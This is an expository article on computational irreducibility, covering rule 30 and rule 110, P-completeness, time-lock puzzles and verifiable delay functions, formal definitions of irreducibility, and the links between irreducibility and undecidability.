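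In his doctoral thesis, Neary (2008) defines the problem as deciding whether a cell is 1 at step t, given the starting row, the cell's position and t. The input must represent t as t marks instead of digits, so that the input is at least t symbols long and a simulation takes polynomial time in its length. An ordinary Turing machine can simulate the t steps in O(t²) time, so the problem belongs to P.

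Matthew Cook had already proved that rule 110 is universal, but his proof made it an extremely slow computer. He showed that rule 110 can imitate *cyclic tag systems*, which are simple programs that rewrite a string. A cyclic tag system has a list of strings and goes through the list in order, over and over. At each step it deletes the first symbol of its current word. If the deleted symbol was 1, it adds the current string from the list to the end of the word. Neary's example has the list 001, 01, 11 and starts with the word 011:

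| Current string from the list | Word | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 001 | 011 | Delete 0 |
| 01 | 11 | Delete 1, add 01 |
| 11 | 101 | Delete 1, add 11 |
| 001 | 0111 | Delete 0 |
| 01 | 111 | Delete 1, add 01 |

Cook connected Turing machines to cyclic tag systems through an older type of system that stores the tape's contents as a count instead of as digits. A tape of n binary symbols can represent a number near 2ⁿ, so the simulation took exponentially longer than the original. Neary and Woods avoided that system, and every stage of their chain of simulations takes only polynomial time. In the thesis version, a cyclic tag system needs O(t² log t) steps to simulate t steps of a given Turing machine.

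Universality alone is not enough to prove that predicting an automaton is P-complete. *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) constructs automata that can carry out any computation, but so inefficiently that predicting them is not P-complete if, as is probably true, P is larger than NL, a class contained in NC. A universal automaton can therefore have a fast parallel shortcut.

Slow imitation also weakens what can be proved about how much work prediction must take. Suppose rule 110 takes about t² steps to imitate t steps of a Turing machine, and nobody can find out what the machine does in those t steps with less than t work. Then nobody can predict T steps of rule 110 with much less than √T work. Simulating those T steps takes about T² work, so this argument doesn't rule out shortcuts that take more than √T work but much less than T².

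*Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) describes, for any k, an automaton that needs nᵏ steps to imitate n steps of a Turing machine. Predicting this automaton is still P-complete, but for starting rows that encode the machine, running the machine directly is a large shortcut. If k is 3, the automaton takes a million steps to do what the machine does in a hundred.

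Neither universality nor P-completeness implies that computing a cell at row N of rule 110 requires simulating every step in order, "without shortcuts". *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) wrongly infers this from rule 110's universality. If P differs from NC, no parallel method can predict rule 110 from every starting row in O(logᵏ t) rounds, but a method that takes √t rounds may exist, and so may one that needs less total work than simulation. If P equals NC, rule 110, the lattice gases and majority voting all have fast parallel shortcuts.

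### Memory

Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that if a multitape Turing machine runs for t steps, another machine can find its answer using only O(√(t log t)) memory. For a trillion steps, √(t log t) is about six million, ignoring constants. The best previous general bound was t / log t, which Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant proved about fifty years earlier.

Williams divides a computation of t steps into blocks of b steps. During one block, the machine can reach only a small part of its tapes, so its state after the block depends on the results of just a few earlier blocks. Those results depend on earlier ones, and tracing the dependencies back from the final block gives a tree about t/b levels high, with the answer at its root.

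The obvious way to evaluate the tree stores a result of length b at each level, which takes about t memory in total and saves nothing. But James Cook and Ian Mertz had recently found a way to reuse the same memory at different levels, even while it still holds results that the computation needs later. With their method, the tree takes memory proportional to b + (t/b) log b. Larger blocks make the tree shorter but each result longer, and memory use is lowest when b is about √(t log t).

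The method saves memory but takes an enormous amount of time. It stores so little that it has to compute the same blocks over and over. The Cook–Mertz procedure also takes time exponential in b to evaluate each block in the special form it requires, so no computer could finish with b in the millions. Williams asks whether a better compromise between time and memory is possible, and he explains why finding one looks difficult.

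The theorem would not save memory in simulating Rule 30, even if running time did not matter. Ordinary simulation for n steps takes about n² operations but stores only one row of about 2n cells at a time, so its memory use is already about the square root of its running time.

The theorem also limits how fast some problems can be solved. Diagonalization shows that machines can solve more problems with more memory, just as they can with more time. Williams combines this with his simulation to prove that some problems solvable in O(n) memory cannot be solved in n^1.99 steps by any Turing machine with several tapes. One such problem is to predict whether a given machine will halt without using more than k cells of memory.

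This lower bound needs no unproved assumption, and it is the strongest known for this type of problem in a general model. Earlier bounds were only about n log n. A machine with k cells can run for exponentially many steps in k before it halts or repeats itself. Simulation may therefore take exponential time, but the proof excludes only methods faster than about n², so most of the supposed barrier remains a conjecture.

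### Puzzles that are meant to take time

Cryptographers are interested in computations without shortcuts, and when they cannot prove that a computation has no shortcut, they assume it. In 1996, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the *time-lock puzzle*, a way to send a message that nobody can read until a certain amount of computing time has passed. To open it, the recipient squares a number, keeps the remainder after division by n, and repeats this t times. The modulus n is the product of two large primes that only the puzzle's author knows.

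A small example has n = 253 and t = 10, starting from 2. The ten squarings give these remainders:

```
squaring     1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8    9   10
remainder    4   16    3    9   81  236   36   31  202   71
```

The answer is 71, which is the remainder of 2^(2^10), or 2^1024, after division by 253.

The author knows that 253 = 11 × 23 and can therefore calculate (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220. By a theorem of Euler's, 2^220 leaves the remainder 1 when divided by 253, so multiples of 220 in the exponent make no difference. Dividing 1,024 by 220 leaves 144, and 2^144 also has the remainder 71. This saves little when there are only ten squarings, but if t were a trillion, the author could find the remainder of 2^t after division by 220 in about forty squarings, and the final exponent would still be less than 220.

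Everyone else is supposed to need all t squarings, one after another. More processors can speed up each squaring, but as far as anyone knows, they cannot start the next one until its input is ready. Nobody has proved that the squarings must be done in sequence. Anyone who factors n can use the author's shortcut, and there might also be a shortcut that doesn't require factoring. Computer scientists have not even shown that the problem is P-complete.

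In 1999 Rivest published the puzzle LCS35, which required about 80 trillion squarings with a modulus of 2,048 bits. He designed it to take 35 years, allowing for faster computers. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after running an ordinary desktop processor for about three and a half years. Another group was finishing at the same time with special hardware that needed only about two months. Both did all the squarings. Rivest had underestimated how fast computers could do each squaring, but neither solution contradicted the assumption that none of them can be skipped.

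Only the creator of a time-lock puzzle can check its result quickly, which is inconvenient when strangers need to check it. *Verifiable delay functions*, which Dan Boneh and colleagues defined in 2018, solve this by adding a short proof that anyone can check. They can help generate public random numbers. If the result takes ten minutes to compute, nobody can test different inputs during the one minute when the system accepts them.

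Benjamin Wesolowski's version also uses repeated squaring, with a modulus whose factors should be unknown to everyone. In the example above, the person who computed 71 receives a random prime, say 7, and divides 1,024 by it, getting 146 with a remainder of 2. The proof is the remainder of 2^146 after division by 253, which is 31. Anyone can check it by confirming that 31⁷ × 2² leaves a remainder of 71 after division by 253. The checker finds the exponent 2 by calculating the remainder of 2^10 after division by 7, which doesn't require ten squarings of large numbers. Real systems use much larger primes so that a cheat cannot prepare for them.

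Other designs have turned out to be less sequential than their inventors thought. Several compute large powers in a finite field, and their designers assumed that computing x^e takes at least log₂ e multiplications in a row. In 2024 Alex Biryukov and colleagues showed that parallel computing can shorten this computation, an attack that affects the proposals MinRoot, Sloth++ and VeeDo. This result is a good reason to treat sequentiality as an assumption, even for functions that experts designed to be sequential.

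### One start, typical starts and approximate answers

Wolfram's main example is a single starting row, and none of the theorems about work or parallel time can show that one given start is hard to predict. Diagonalization needs an input for every program it rules out. P-completeness proofs need a different starting state for each circuit, and for rule 110 those states include a special repeating background. A row with one black cell cannot encode these circuits. Zenil and colleagues reject the usual complexity classes as a measure of irreducibility because the classes do not apply to a machine with one fixed input. Wolfram's questions about rule 30's center column treat the step number as the input, but then the input is only a number, and the proof methods described here do not apply.

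Prediction may also be easier from typical starting conditions than from the worst ones. Moore and Nordahl mention diffusion-limited aggregation, a model in which wandering particles stick together and form a branching cluster. Predicting it is P-complete, yet Moriarty, Machta and Greenlaw found a parallel method that on average takes fewer rounds than simulation, by more than a constant factor. Time-lock puzzles are useful only if almost every modulus of the right kind gives a hard puzzle, which cryptographers assume but have not proved.

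Approximate answers can be easy even where exact ones are hard. Moore and Nordahl point out that their result about particles does not apply to fluids, where only averages matter. They compare the fluid case with an automaton of colliding billiard balls. The automaton is universal, but its large-scale behavior follows the heat equation, which is linear and easy to solve. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* also finds predictable large-scale features in rule 110, although some of them are trivial.

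## Formal definitions of irreducibility and the unsolved case of rule 30

To prove that rule 30 is irreducible, mathematicians first need a precise definition of irreducibility. Zwirn and Delahaye proposed one in 2011. It formalizes Wolfram's idea that the only way to reach step n is to go through every earlier step, but it also allows for programs that go through something very similar to those steps.

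### A path through every earlier step

Let Eₙ be the row at step n of a cellular automaton with a fixed starting row. An *enumerating machine* is a Turing machine that simulates the automaton by taking n as input and writing E₁, E₂ and so on in order up to Eₙ. It is *efficient* if no other enumerating machine for the same automaton is faster by more than a constant factor. For rule 30, an efficient machine takes about n² steps, because the first n rows contain about n² cells and the machine has to write them all.

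Let T(n) be the efficient machine's running time. It spends T(n)/n steps on an average row, which is about n steps for rule 30. A Turing machine can approximate an enumerating machine by producing the rows in an encoded form that is easy to decode. Formally, it is an *approximation* if it produces data r₁, r₂, …, rₙ in order on its way to step n, and a single program P can convert each rᵢ into the true row Eᵢ in a time that becomes negligible compared with T(i)/i as i grows.

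Zwirn and Delahaye call an automaton irreducible if every Turing machine that computes Eₙ for all n is an approximation. The same definition works for any function f on the whole numbers, with f(i) in place of Eᵢ.

They prove that no Turing machine can compute the rows of an irreducible automaton faster than an efficient enumerating machine, apart from a constant factor. Any machine M that computes the rows is by definition an approximation, so we can make it pause after each rᵢ, run P, write Eᵢ and continue. The modified machine writes every row in order, so it is an enumerating machine and needs at least about T(n) steps. For rule 30, the pause at row i takes a negligible fraction of i steps. Since 1 + 2 + … + n is about n²/2, the pauses together take a negligible fraction of n² steps, so M must take about n² steps even without them.

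The definition already assumes the difficult part of Wolfram's claim, that every possible program has to pass through all the earlier states. The theorem only adds up the time taken by the pauses. Its converse does not follow, because a function with no fast program might still have a slow one that does not pass through those states.

### Testing the candidates

Nobody has proved that any function satisfies the definition. Zwirn and Delahaye list six candidates: 2ⁿ written in decimal, n!, the nth prime number, the logistic map with a limited number of digits, and rules 30 and 110. By their theorem, a candidate fails if some program is faster than enumeration by more than a constant factor, and the first three fail this test.

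Listing 2¹, 2², …, 2ⁿ in decimal takes on the order of n² steps, because 2ⁱ has about 0.3i digits. For n = 1,000,000, the list has about 150 billion digits. Repeated squaring reaches 2ⁿ by computing only about log n of these powers. Since 1971, computer scientists have known how to multiply two N-digit numbers in little more than N log N steps. The numbers double in length with each squaring, so the last squaring takes about as long as all the others together. Computing 2ⁿ therefore takes little more than n log n steps.

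Writing out 1!, 2!, …, n! takes at least order n² log n steps. A faster program for n! multiplies the numbers from 1 to n in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on. For 8! it computes 2, 12, 30 and 56, then 24 and 1,680, and finally 40,320, without computing 5!, 6! or 7!. Fast multiplication helps most when the two factors have similar lengths, as they do here, and the total number of steps is n times a power of log n.

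A program that lists the first n primes needs at least n steps. But a program can find the nth prime without listing the earlier ones, by counting the primes up to different limits until it finds where the count reaches n. For example, we can count the numbers up to 100 that are not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 by subtracting the multiples of each (117 in all), adding back the multiples of any two (45), and subtracting the multiples of any three (6). This leaves 22 numbers, which are 1 and 21 primes, so with 2, 3, 5 and 7 there are 25 primes up to 100. In 1987 Jeffrey Lagarias and Andrew Odlyzko published a method that counts the primes up to x in not much more than √x operations. It uses so little memory that even a Turing machine, which has to move along its tape to reach each stored value, would find the nth prime faster this way than by listing primes.

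The logistic map fails too if the program rounds every value to a fixed number of digits, because only finitely many values are then possible and the sequence must eventually repeat. With two decimals and a start at 0.30, it runs 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.04, 0.15, 0.51, 1.00, 0 and stays at 0. A program can store the values up to the first repetition and find any later one by dividing n by the length of the cycle. If the program instead starts with a short value and keeps every digit, the number of digits doubles at each step. Writing the last value then takes nearly as long as computing all of them, so a shortcut can't save much time, but only for the trivial reason that the output is so long.

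The two remaining candidates are cellular automata. Zwirn and Delahaye sort the elementary rules in a table by how long they take to simulate and to compute directly. The row for rules with no known direct method contains "90, 110", but rule 90 is also in the row above, with a direct method that takes O(n) steps. The 90 must be a misprint for 30. The table covers only starts from a single black cell, and rule 110 is also a poor candidate from that start because, according to Wolfram's 2002 book, its pattern settles down after 2,780 steps and then repeats every 240 steps. Rule 110 may still be irreducible for more complicated starting rows.

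### Repairing the definition

Taken literally, the 2011 definition also excludes rule 30. Rule 135 is rule 30 with black and white exchanged, so a program can run rule 135 and swap the colors at the end. This program is essentially simulating rule 30, but swapping the colors in row i means changing every cell, which takes order i steps. The definition allows only a negligible fraction of that, so the program does not count as an approximation and rule 30 does not count as irreducible.

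Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, relaxed the limit so that P's running time can be proportional to the average time per row. With a smaller limit, P would not have time to write a row whose length grows with n. He made other changes to the definition of an approximation after the logician Serge Grigorieff found a counterexample to the original. The new version applies only to functions that have a fastest program up to a constant factor, so it leaves out the functions in Blum's speed-up theorem.

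Zwirn also distinguishes two strengths of irreducibility. A function is *strongly irreducible* if every program for it follows an approximation for every n, and *irreducible* if every program does so for infinitely many n. The weaker form covers a function that is hard to compute for odd n but equals 1 for even n.

The new definition still requires more than the absence of a shortcut. In rule 30, a cell's color depends on the three cells above it. Those three cells lie on the cell's own diagonal, running down and to the left, and on the two diagonals before it. A program can therefore compute one diagonal at a time, keep only the last two, and collect the bottom cells to form row n. It performs about n² updates, as ordinary simulation does, but never holds a complete earlier row. Unless there is a quick way to recover those rows from what it keeps, this program is not an approximation. Rule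 30 would then fail the definition even if no program could take fewer than n² steps.

The 2013 paper notes that a program for 3ⁿ can skip many of the earlier values and that a program for n! can multiply the numbers in any order, but it does not formally withdraw these early candidates. Zwirn proposes two new ones. The first numbers the starting patterns of the Game of Life and counts how many of the first n are still alive after n steps. The second numbers all finite binary strings and counts how many of the first n belong to some set that a program can recognize. The second candidate depends on the set, because fast prime counting provides a shortcut if the set is the prime numbers written in binary.

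By 2023, Zwirn's list of candidates for irreducibility no longer included 2ⁿ, n!, the nth prime or the logistic map. It now included rule 110 and Langton's ant, an automaton in which an "ant" turns right on black squares and left on white ones, changes the color of the square and moves forward. If the grid starts empty, after about 10,000 steps the ant begins repeating a 104-step pattern that carries it away in a straight line. Simple arithmetic then gives its position at any later step, so the ant is also a candidate only from other starting grids. Zwirn writes that proving the existence of any irreducible function is an open problem.

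### Costs that add up

*A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (Gorard, 2023) starts from a simpler definition. A Turing machine's n-step computation on one fixed input is reducible if some Turing machine gets the same answer in fewer than n steps. Because a machine can print a stored answer when the input is fixed, almost every long computation with a short answer is reducible by this definition.

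Gorard then restates the idea in category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the arrows that connect them. The objects are a machine's states, and an arrow from X to Y is a computation that leads from X to Y. Each arrow is assigned the minimum number of steps its computation requires. If that minimum is 3 from X to Y and 4 from Y to Z, then it is at most 7 from X to Z. The combined computation is irreducible if its minimum is exactly 7. If the minimum is 5, the difference of 2 measures how reducible the computation is. A *functor* is a map that preserves the way arrows combine, and in Gorard's words "irreducibility is functoriality". He extends the definition to branching computations, where he also asks whether step counts add up across parallel branches.

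This definition describes the known shortcuts well. For rule 90, a leap of 512 steps takes about as much work as a single step, far less than the sum of the work for each step. But the definition must also specify which machines can be used to measure the work. If only the original machine is allowed, the work always adds up, because a deterministic machine has only one route from X to Z. Gorard illustrates the definition with a two-state, two-symbol machine whose work adds up over four steps, and he concludes that all the computations shown are irreducible. If any machine is allowed, however, one can again avoid nearly all the work by printing a stored answer. The definition needs a restriction that excludes stored answers but allows real shortcuts.

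### Computational sourcehood

In *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, a paper on free will, Krumm and Müller (2021) call a process the *computational source* of its behavior if a successful prediction typically has to contain a step-by-step copy of the process, however long the prediction takes. They imagine a cook who sometimes makes a certain omelette in memory of his late wife, and a computer locked in a safe that predicts his breakfast from a perfect scan of his apartment and brain. They argue that the cook's freedom depends on whether the computer had to represent his thoughts to get the answer, and that it makes no difference whether the computer finishes before or after breakfast.

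One conjecture is that a universal machine U, which can reproduce the output of any machine T, usually does so by simulating T step by step. Textbook universal machines work this way, but the conjecture covers every possible universal machine.

Krumm and Müller make four attempts to define computational irreducibility precisely. The first requires a universal machine U to simulate every machine T. This fails if T spends a long time computing a huge prime and then outputs nothing, because U could include a special check for T and stop immediately. The second requires U to simulate infinitely many machines rather than all of them, but these might all be nearly identical, so the third requires U to simulate a "sufficiently diverse" set.

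The third version also requires a simple function that reads T's current state from U's. This requirement is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because a machine that only counts its steps, by writing marks on a tape, would qualify as a simulation of every machine. A function can read the number of marks, t, and run T for t steps itself. Requiring the function to run in linear time does not help, because a tape with t marks allows it about t steps. The requirement is too strong because a universal machine can encrypt its copy of T's tape with a key that takes exponential time to compute, and decrypt only the cells it is using. The machine still simulates T step by step, but no simple function can read the copy.

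The fourth version requires similar states of T to correspond to similar states of U. Krumm and Müller have no rigorous definition of "similar" and leave the conjecture unsettled. They note that Zwirn and Delahaye also put a time limit on reading out states. Zwirn's limit excludes the counter because it gives P only about as much time as one step of simulation takes. But encryption is a problem for his definition too, because it requires every program that computes a function to be an approximation, including slow programs that encrypt their intermediate results.

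| Definition | What it quantifies over | What it implies | Natural processes known to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwirn and Delahaye | Every program that computes the function, for all n | No program beats enumeration by more than a constant factor | None, and rule 30 fails if we take the definition literally |
| Zwirn, strong form | The same, with a looser limit on P | The same | None |
| Zwirn, ordinary form | Every program, for infinitely many n | Every program is about as slow as enumeration infinitely often | None |
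| Gorard | All machines that could perform a given computation | The costs of successive computations add up exactly | All deterministic processes if only the original machine may compete, but no long computation with a short answer if any machine may |
| Krumm and Müller | Every universal machine, and a diverse set of machines that it imitates | Even slow predictions typically contain a copy of the process | None |

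### Experiments on small Turing machines

Researchers can also look for shortcuts experimentally. Zenil and colleagues ran all 2,985,984 Turing machines with three states and two symbols on the inputs 0 to 20, for up to 1,000 steps each. When a machine did not finish on some inputs, they used a program that finds formulas for number sequences to predict the missing results from the others. They then ran the machines for longer and counted a prediction as correct only if it gave the right output, running time and amount of tape used.

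On the first attempt, the predictor completed 3,368 sequences and got 90 wrong. The researchers then improved the predictor and ran the machines for longer. After that, it made no wrong predictions and failed to complete the results of only eight machines, 0.47% of the 1,684 left after removing duplicates. One of the eight needed 894,481,409 steps to halt. In a sample of 30,955 machines with four states, the predictor failed on 69. The paper reports this as a ".78 success rate", but the success rate works out to 99.78%.

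These machines may still have shortcuts, despite the failures. One of the eight uncompleted output sequences begins 21, 43, 1367, 2735, 1398111, 2796223, where every second number is one more than twice the number before it. For one of the four-state machines, the predictor was given the running times 4,859, 7,287, 14,579 and 21,867 and predicted 45,925 as the next. The correct value was 43,739, which is 3 × 14,579 + 2, just as 14,579 is 3 × 4,859 + 2.

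The high success rate is not good evidence against irreducibility either, because most machines this small do something simple. The experiment also tested predictions of a machine's output for a new input, whereas Wolfram's question about rule 30 is what a single run will do at a later step.

### The rule 30 prizes

In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 each for answers to three questions about rule 30's center column. Does the column always remain non-periodic? Do black and white cells occur equally often on average? Does computing the nth cell require computational effort of at least order n? All three appear to be open as of October 2026.

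A known argument partly answers the first question by showing that no two neighboring columns can both become periodic. In rule 30, a cell's new color is p XOR (q OR r), where p, q and r are the previous colors of its left neighbor, the cell itself and its right neighbor. We can therefore recover p from the new color, q and r. If two neighboring columns both repeated from some step on, the column to their left would also repeat from that step with a common period, and so would every column further left. But a column far enough to the left stays white for many periods after that step and then turns black when the pattern reaches it, which is a contradiction. The argument does not rule out the center column alone becoming periodic.

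For the second question, the first billion cells contain 50,076 more black cells than white ones. In a billion fair coin tosses, the difference between heads and tails would have a standard deviation of about 31,600, so the imbalance is unremarkable. A proof that the colors balance in the long run would not show that the column is hard to predict, since a column that alternated between black and white would balance too.

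The best known method for finding the nth cell is still essentially simulation. Lookup tables grow too quickly to provide a shortcut, but they can save some work. A table with 32,768 entries can advance five neighboring cells by five steps, replacing 25 updates with one lookup. The block size can grow only in proportion to log n, so the method saves a factor of about (log n)² at most. No known method reduces the work to a smaller power of n, such as n^1.9.

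The bound in the third question is much lower than n². A positive answer would also settle the first question, because if the column were periodic, a program could find any cell from the remainder when n is divided by the period. It would rule out any formula that takes only about log n steps, but not a program that finds the nth cell with order n work, so it might not prove that rule 30 has no shortcut.

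## Irreducibility and undecidability

A program can always find the color of rule 30's nth center cell by simulation, given enough time, but some questions about simple processes are *undecidable*, meaning that no program can answer them even with unlimited time. Wolfram treats undecidability as a consequence of irreducibility, but a process can have either property without the other.

### The halting theorem and Rice's theorem

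A question is undecidable if it covers infinitely many cases and no single algorithm answers it correctly in all of them. The standard example is whether a given program will ever halt on a given input. The proof that no algorithm can decide this goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936.

Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. We could use H to build a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program halts on its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When we run D on its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts. H is therefore wrong about D, so no such H exists.

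The time hierarchy theorem uses the same diagonal argument with a time limit. A slower program can still determine whether a program halts within that limit, but no program can determine in every case whether a program ever halts. If a program does halt, running it for long enough will show this. Wolfram gives the example of a cellular automaton pattern that dies out after 36 steps. But a pattern that is still growing after a trillion steps might die out later or never.

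Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this result to almost every question about what programs compute. A program defines a function that has an output for each input on which the program halts and no output for the rest. If some programs' functions have a property and others' don't, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether its function has that property.

For example, suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program outputs 7 on input 3. To find out whether program p halts on input x, write a new program that runs p on x, discards the result and outputs 7. The new program outputs 7 on input 3 exactly when p halts on x, so the algorithm would solve the halting problem. The same argument works for other properties.

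Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes, not properties of the program's text or speed. An algorithm can check whether a program has fewer than a thousand symbols, or whether it halts within a million steps on input 3. The theorem also concerns the full set of programs in a general-purpose language, so a property that is undecidable in general may be decidable for a restricted set. For instance, a program always halts if each of its loops has a fixed number of repetitions.

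The theorem does rule out a general test for shortcuts. Whether a function can be computed in O(n²) steps depends only on the function, and some functions can be computed that fast while others can't. So no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the same function can be computed in O(n²) steps. Mathematicians may still be able to settle the question for a particular program, such as a simulation of rule 30.

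### How rule 110 computes

In rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right neighbor is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbors are black. All other cells keep their color. Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that this rule is universal. Matthew Cook found a proof while working as Wolfram's assistant and published it in 2004 in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*.

Rule 110 has a repeating background, the *ether*, through which small patterns called gliders move. Cook used groups of gliders to build a cyclic tag system, which rewrites a word using a list of strings. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, describe the parts:

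| Gliders | Motion | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Tape symbols | None | The current word, with its first symbol on the right |
| Leaders | Left | Start each string on the list and read one symbol of the word |
| Table data | Left, behind a leader | The strings on the list, repeated endlessly |
| Moving data | Left, through the tape symbols | A string on its way to the end of the word |
| Ossifiers | Right | Turn moving data into new tape symbols |

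A leader arrives from the right and destroys the first symbol of the word. If the symbol was 0, the collision produces a glider that erases the string behind the leader. If it was 1, the collision turns that string into moving data, which passes through the rest of the word without changing it. At the far end, the moving data meets ossifiers coming from the left and becomes tape symbols. In the earlier example, with the word 011 and the list 001, 01, 11, the first leader hits a 0 and the string 001 disappears. The second leader hits a 1, so 01 crosses the remaining symbol and joins the end of the word.

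The result of a collision depends on the exact spacing of the gliders. Cook's construction works only if the length of every string is a multiple of six, so he pads each symbol with five 0s and each string on the list with five empty strings. Cotler and colleagues simulated the construction and found that Cook's leader for an empty string seems to fail when two empty strings come in a row, which the padding makes unavoidable. They fixed this by adding another kind of leader. Richard (2008) gives a separate proof of universality that avoids much of Cook's casework.

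A claim of universality also depends on how much work it takes to translate a program into a starting row and read off the result. If the translation were hard enough, it could do the computation itself. Cotler and colleagues prove that for rule 110 the translation takes only polynomial time.

In *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, Cook (2009) shows how to translate any Turing machine, by way of a tag system, into a starting row for Rule 110. When the machine halts, the tag system stops adding strings to the word. The ossifiers then have no moving data to meet, and one of them eventually hits a tape symbol. This collision creates a glider that never appears otherwise, along with the cell sequence 01101001101000. Whether this sequence ever appears is undecidable, because a program that could tell for every such starting row would solve the halting problem.

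These starting rows need patterns that repeat forever on both sides. According to the Esolang wiki article *Rule 110*, nobody knows whether the rule is universal when it starts from a finite pattern on a white background.

Questions that are undecidable for rule 110 are also undecidable for any system that imitates it. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, assigns rules 36, 37 and 5 to successive cells, repeating in that order along the row. Each rule on its own soon produces frozen or oscillating patterns. But three steps of the mixture reproduce one step of rule 110 if 100 stands for a white cell of rule 110 and 000 for a black one. For example, an all-black row starts as 000000…, becomes 011011… and then 100100…, and doesn't change on the third step. The result encodes an all-white row, which is what rule 110 produces from an all-black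 one.

### Undecidable questions and costly answers

The question of whether the 14 cells ever appear has no time limit. Whether a given cell is black at step one million is decidable, because running the simulation to that step always gives the answer. Computational irreducibility concerns how much computation it takes to get such an answer.

Every question about a finite system is decidable, but answering it may take a very long time. Suppose we join 100 cells of rule 110 into a ring. The ring has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so it must eventually return to an earlier one and then repeat that cycle forever. A program can run the ring until this happens and answer any question about its future, but that could take up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps. For machines with limited memory, a lower bound on the number of steps follows from Williams's theorem.

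A process can also have a shortcut even when some questions about it are undecidable. Suppose a universal machine waits 2 steps before its first step, 4 before its second, 8 before its third, and so on. Whether it ever halts is still undecidable. But we can find the slowed machine's state at step one million by computing only 18 steps of the original machine, because it spends the rest of the time waiting. The saving is exponential, so the slowed machine is not irreducible.

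Most of a universal machine's inputs may be easy to predict, even without the waiting. Suppose a machine halts immediately unless its input begins with fifty 1s, in which case it runs the rest of the input as a program. This machine is universal, so its halting problem is undecidable. Yet if we always predict that it will halt, we are wrong for at most one in 2⁵⁰ inputs of any given length, or about one in a quadrillion.

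### One predictor or many

Tabatabaei Ghomi thinks the halting problem is the closest interpretation of what Wolfram means by irreducibility, but objects that it proves very little. The halting theorem rules out a single algorithm that is right about every case, but not many algorithms that are each right about a broad range of cases, so scientists can accept the theorem and still predict particular systems.

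He is right about the theorem, as the machine with fifty 1s shows. But having many predictors is useful only if we know which one to trust. If one predictor always answers "halts" and another always answers "never halts", one of them is right about any given machine, but we don't know which. Even if we use only predictors that never give a wrong answer but may decline to answer, any finite group of them leaves infinitely many cases unanswered. Otherwise we could run them all, store the finitely many missing answers in a table, and solve the halting problem.

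The objection therefore leaves some cases that no group of reliable predictors can handle, but it does show that universality alone does not make a particular system unpredictable. A claim that a system is unpredictable needs a separate argument that the system is one of these hard cases. The objection does not affect claims about how much computation a prediction takes. Rule 30's center cell at step n is decidable for every n, so the halting theorem is no evidence for or against a shortcut for computing it.

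### Particles and fluids

*Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) showed that a single particle moving in three dimensions under suitable forces can act as a Turing machine. Almost any question about its long-term motion is then undecidable. This is a stronger limit than chaos imposes, because it holds even if we know the particle's starting position exactly.

Moore's method stores the machine's tape in the digits of two coordinates, x and y. The digits of y are the symbols from the machine's head rightward, and the digits of x are the symbols to its left, starting with the nearest. If x = 0.31 and y = 0.274, the head is reading a 2. When the head moves one place to the right, the 2 passes from y to x, so x = 0.231 and y = 0.74. This stretches distances tenfold in the y direction and shrinks them tenfold in the x direction, which a smooth motion can do. Writing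 a symbol changes only the first digits.

The method requires unlimited precision. The symbol twenty places from the head is stored as the twentieth decimal, so an error there reaches the head after about twenty moves and makes the machine read the wrong symbol. A computer that rounded the coordinates to twenty decimals would have only finitely many states, so its long-term behavior would be decidable. A program must also be able to produce the starting digits. Otherwise the digits could contain all the answers in advance, and shifting them would seem to compute anything.

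Cardona, Miranda and colleagues applied Moore's method to fluids in *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (2020). In their steady flow, a particle keeps returning to a small disk, and the point where it lands each time encodes the next stage of a computation. The particle's path is therefore undecidable. But the velocity at each point is trivial to predict, because in a steady flow it never changes.

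The fluid has no viscosity, and it moves in a curved space whose geometry was chosen to suit the flow. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) describes a similar flow in ordinary space. It is based on a flow in the plane that tolerates only errors that shrink rapidly with distance. For flows that change over time, Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2021), in *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore*, needed a space that may have as many as 10³⁵ dimensions.

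Other results depend on infinite size instead of infinite precision. Wolfram Science's *[Undecidability in] natural systems* describes a model of magnetism in which it is undecidable whether given forces produce a phase transition (an abrupt change in the material's state) in an infinitely large sample.

David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that physical examples of undecidability set "inviolable" limits. This holds for the mathematical models, but real matter does not meet their assumptions. A real fluid could not store a long tape in the decimals of a particle's position, because in a tank one meter wide the tenth decimal place is already about the size of an atom.

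### Predictors inside the system

A predictor can also fail because it is part of the system it predicts. Suppose a computer has to announce at noon whether a lamp will be on one minute later, and an engineer has wired the lamp to do the opposite of what the computer announces. However powerful the computer is, its announcement will be wrong, just as H is wrong about D in the halting proof. Anyone who knows the wiring and hears the announcement can predict the lamp perfectly.

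The computer could be right if it kept its prediction secret. An announced prediction can also come true if small changes in it cause only small changes in how people respond. Suppose a forecast of election turnout affects turnout in this way. A forecast of 0% cannot be too high and a forecast of 100% cannot be too low, so some forecast from 0% to 100% must be exactly right.

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) generalizes the problem to any device that observes, predicts or remembers, whatever the laws of physics are. The basic difficulty is that such a device can't correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be no?", because both yes and no would be wrong.

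In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert applies this reasoning to Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that knows the present state of the universe and calculates its entire future. Adding a second demon to answer the questions the first cannot does not help, because the two together form another device with the same limitation. Wolpert also defines a counterpart of the universal Turing machine, called a strong inference device, and proves that no universe can contain more than one.

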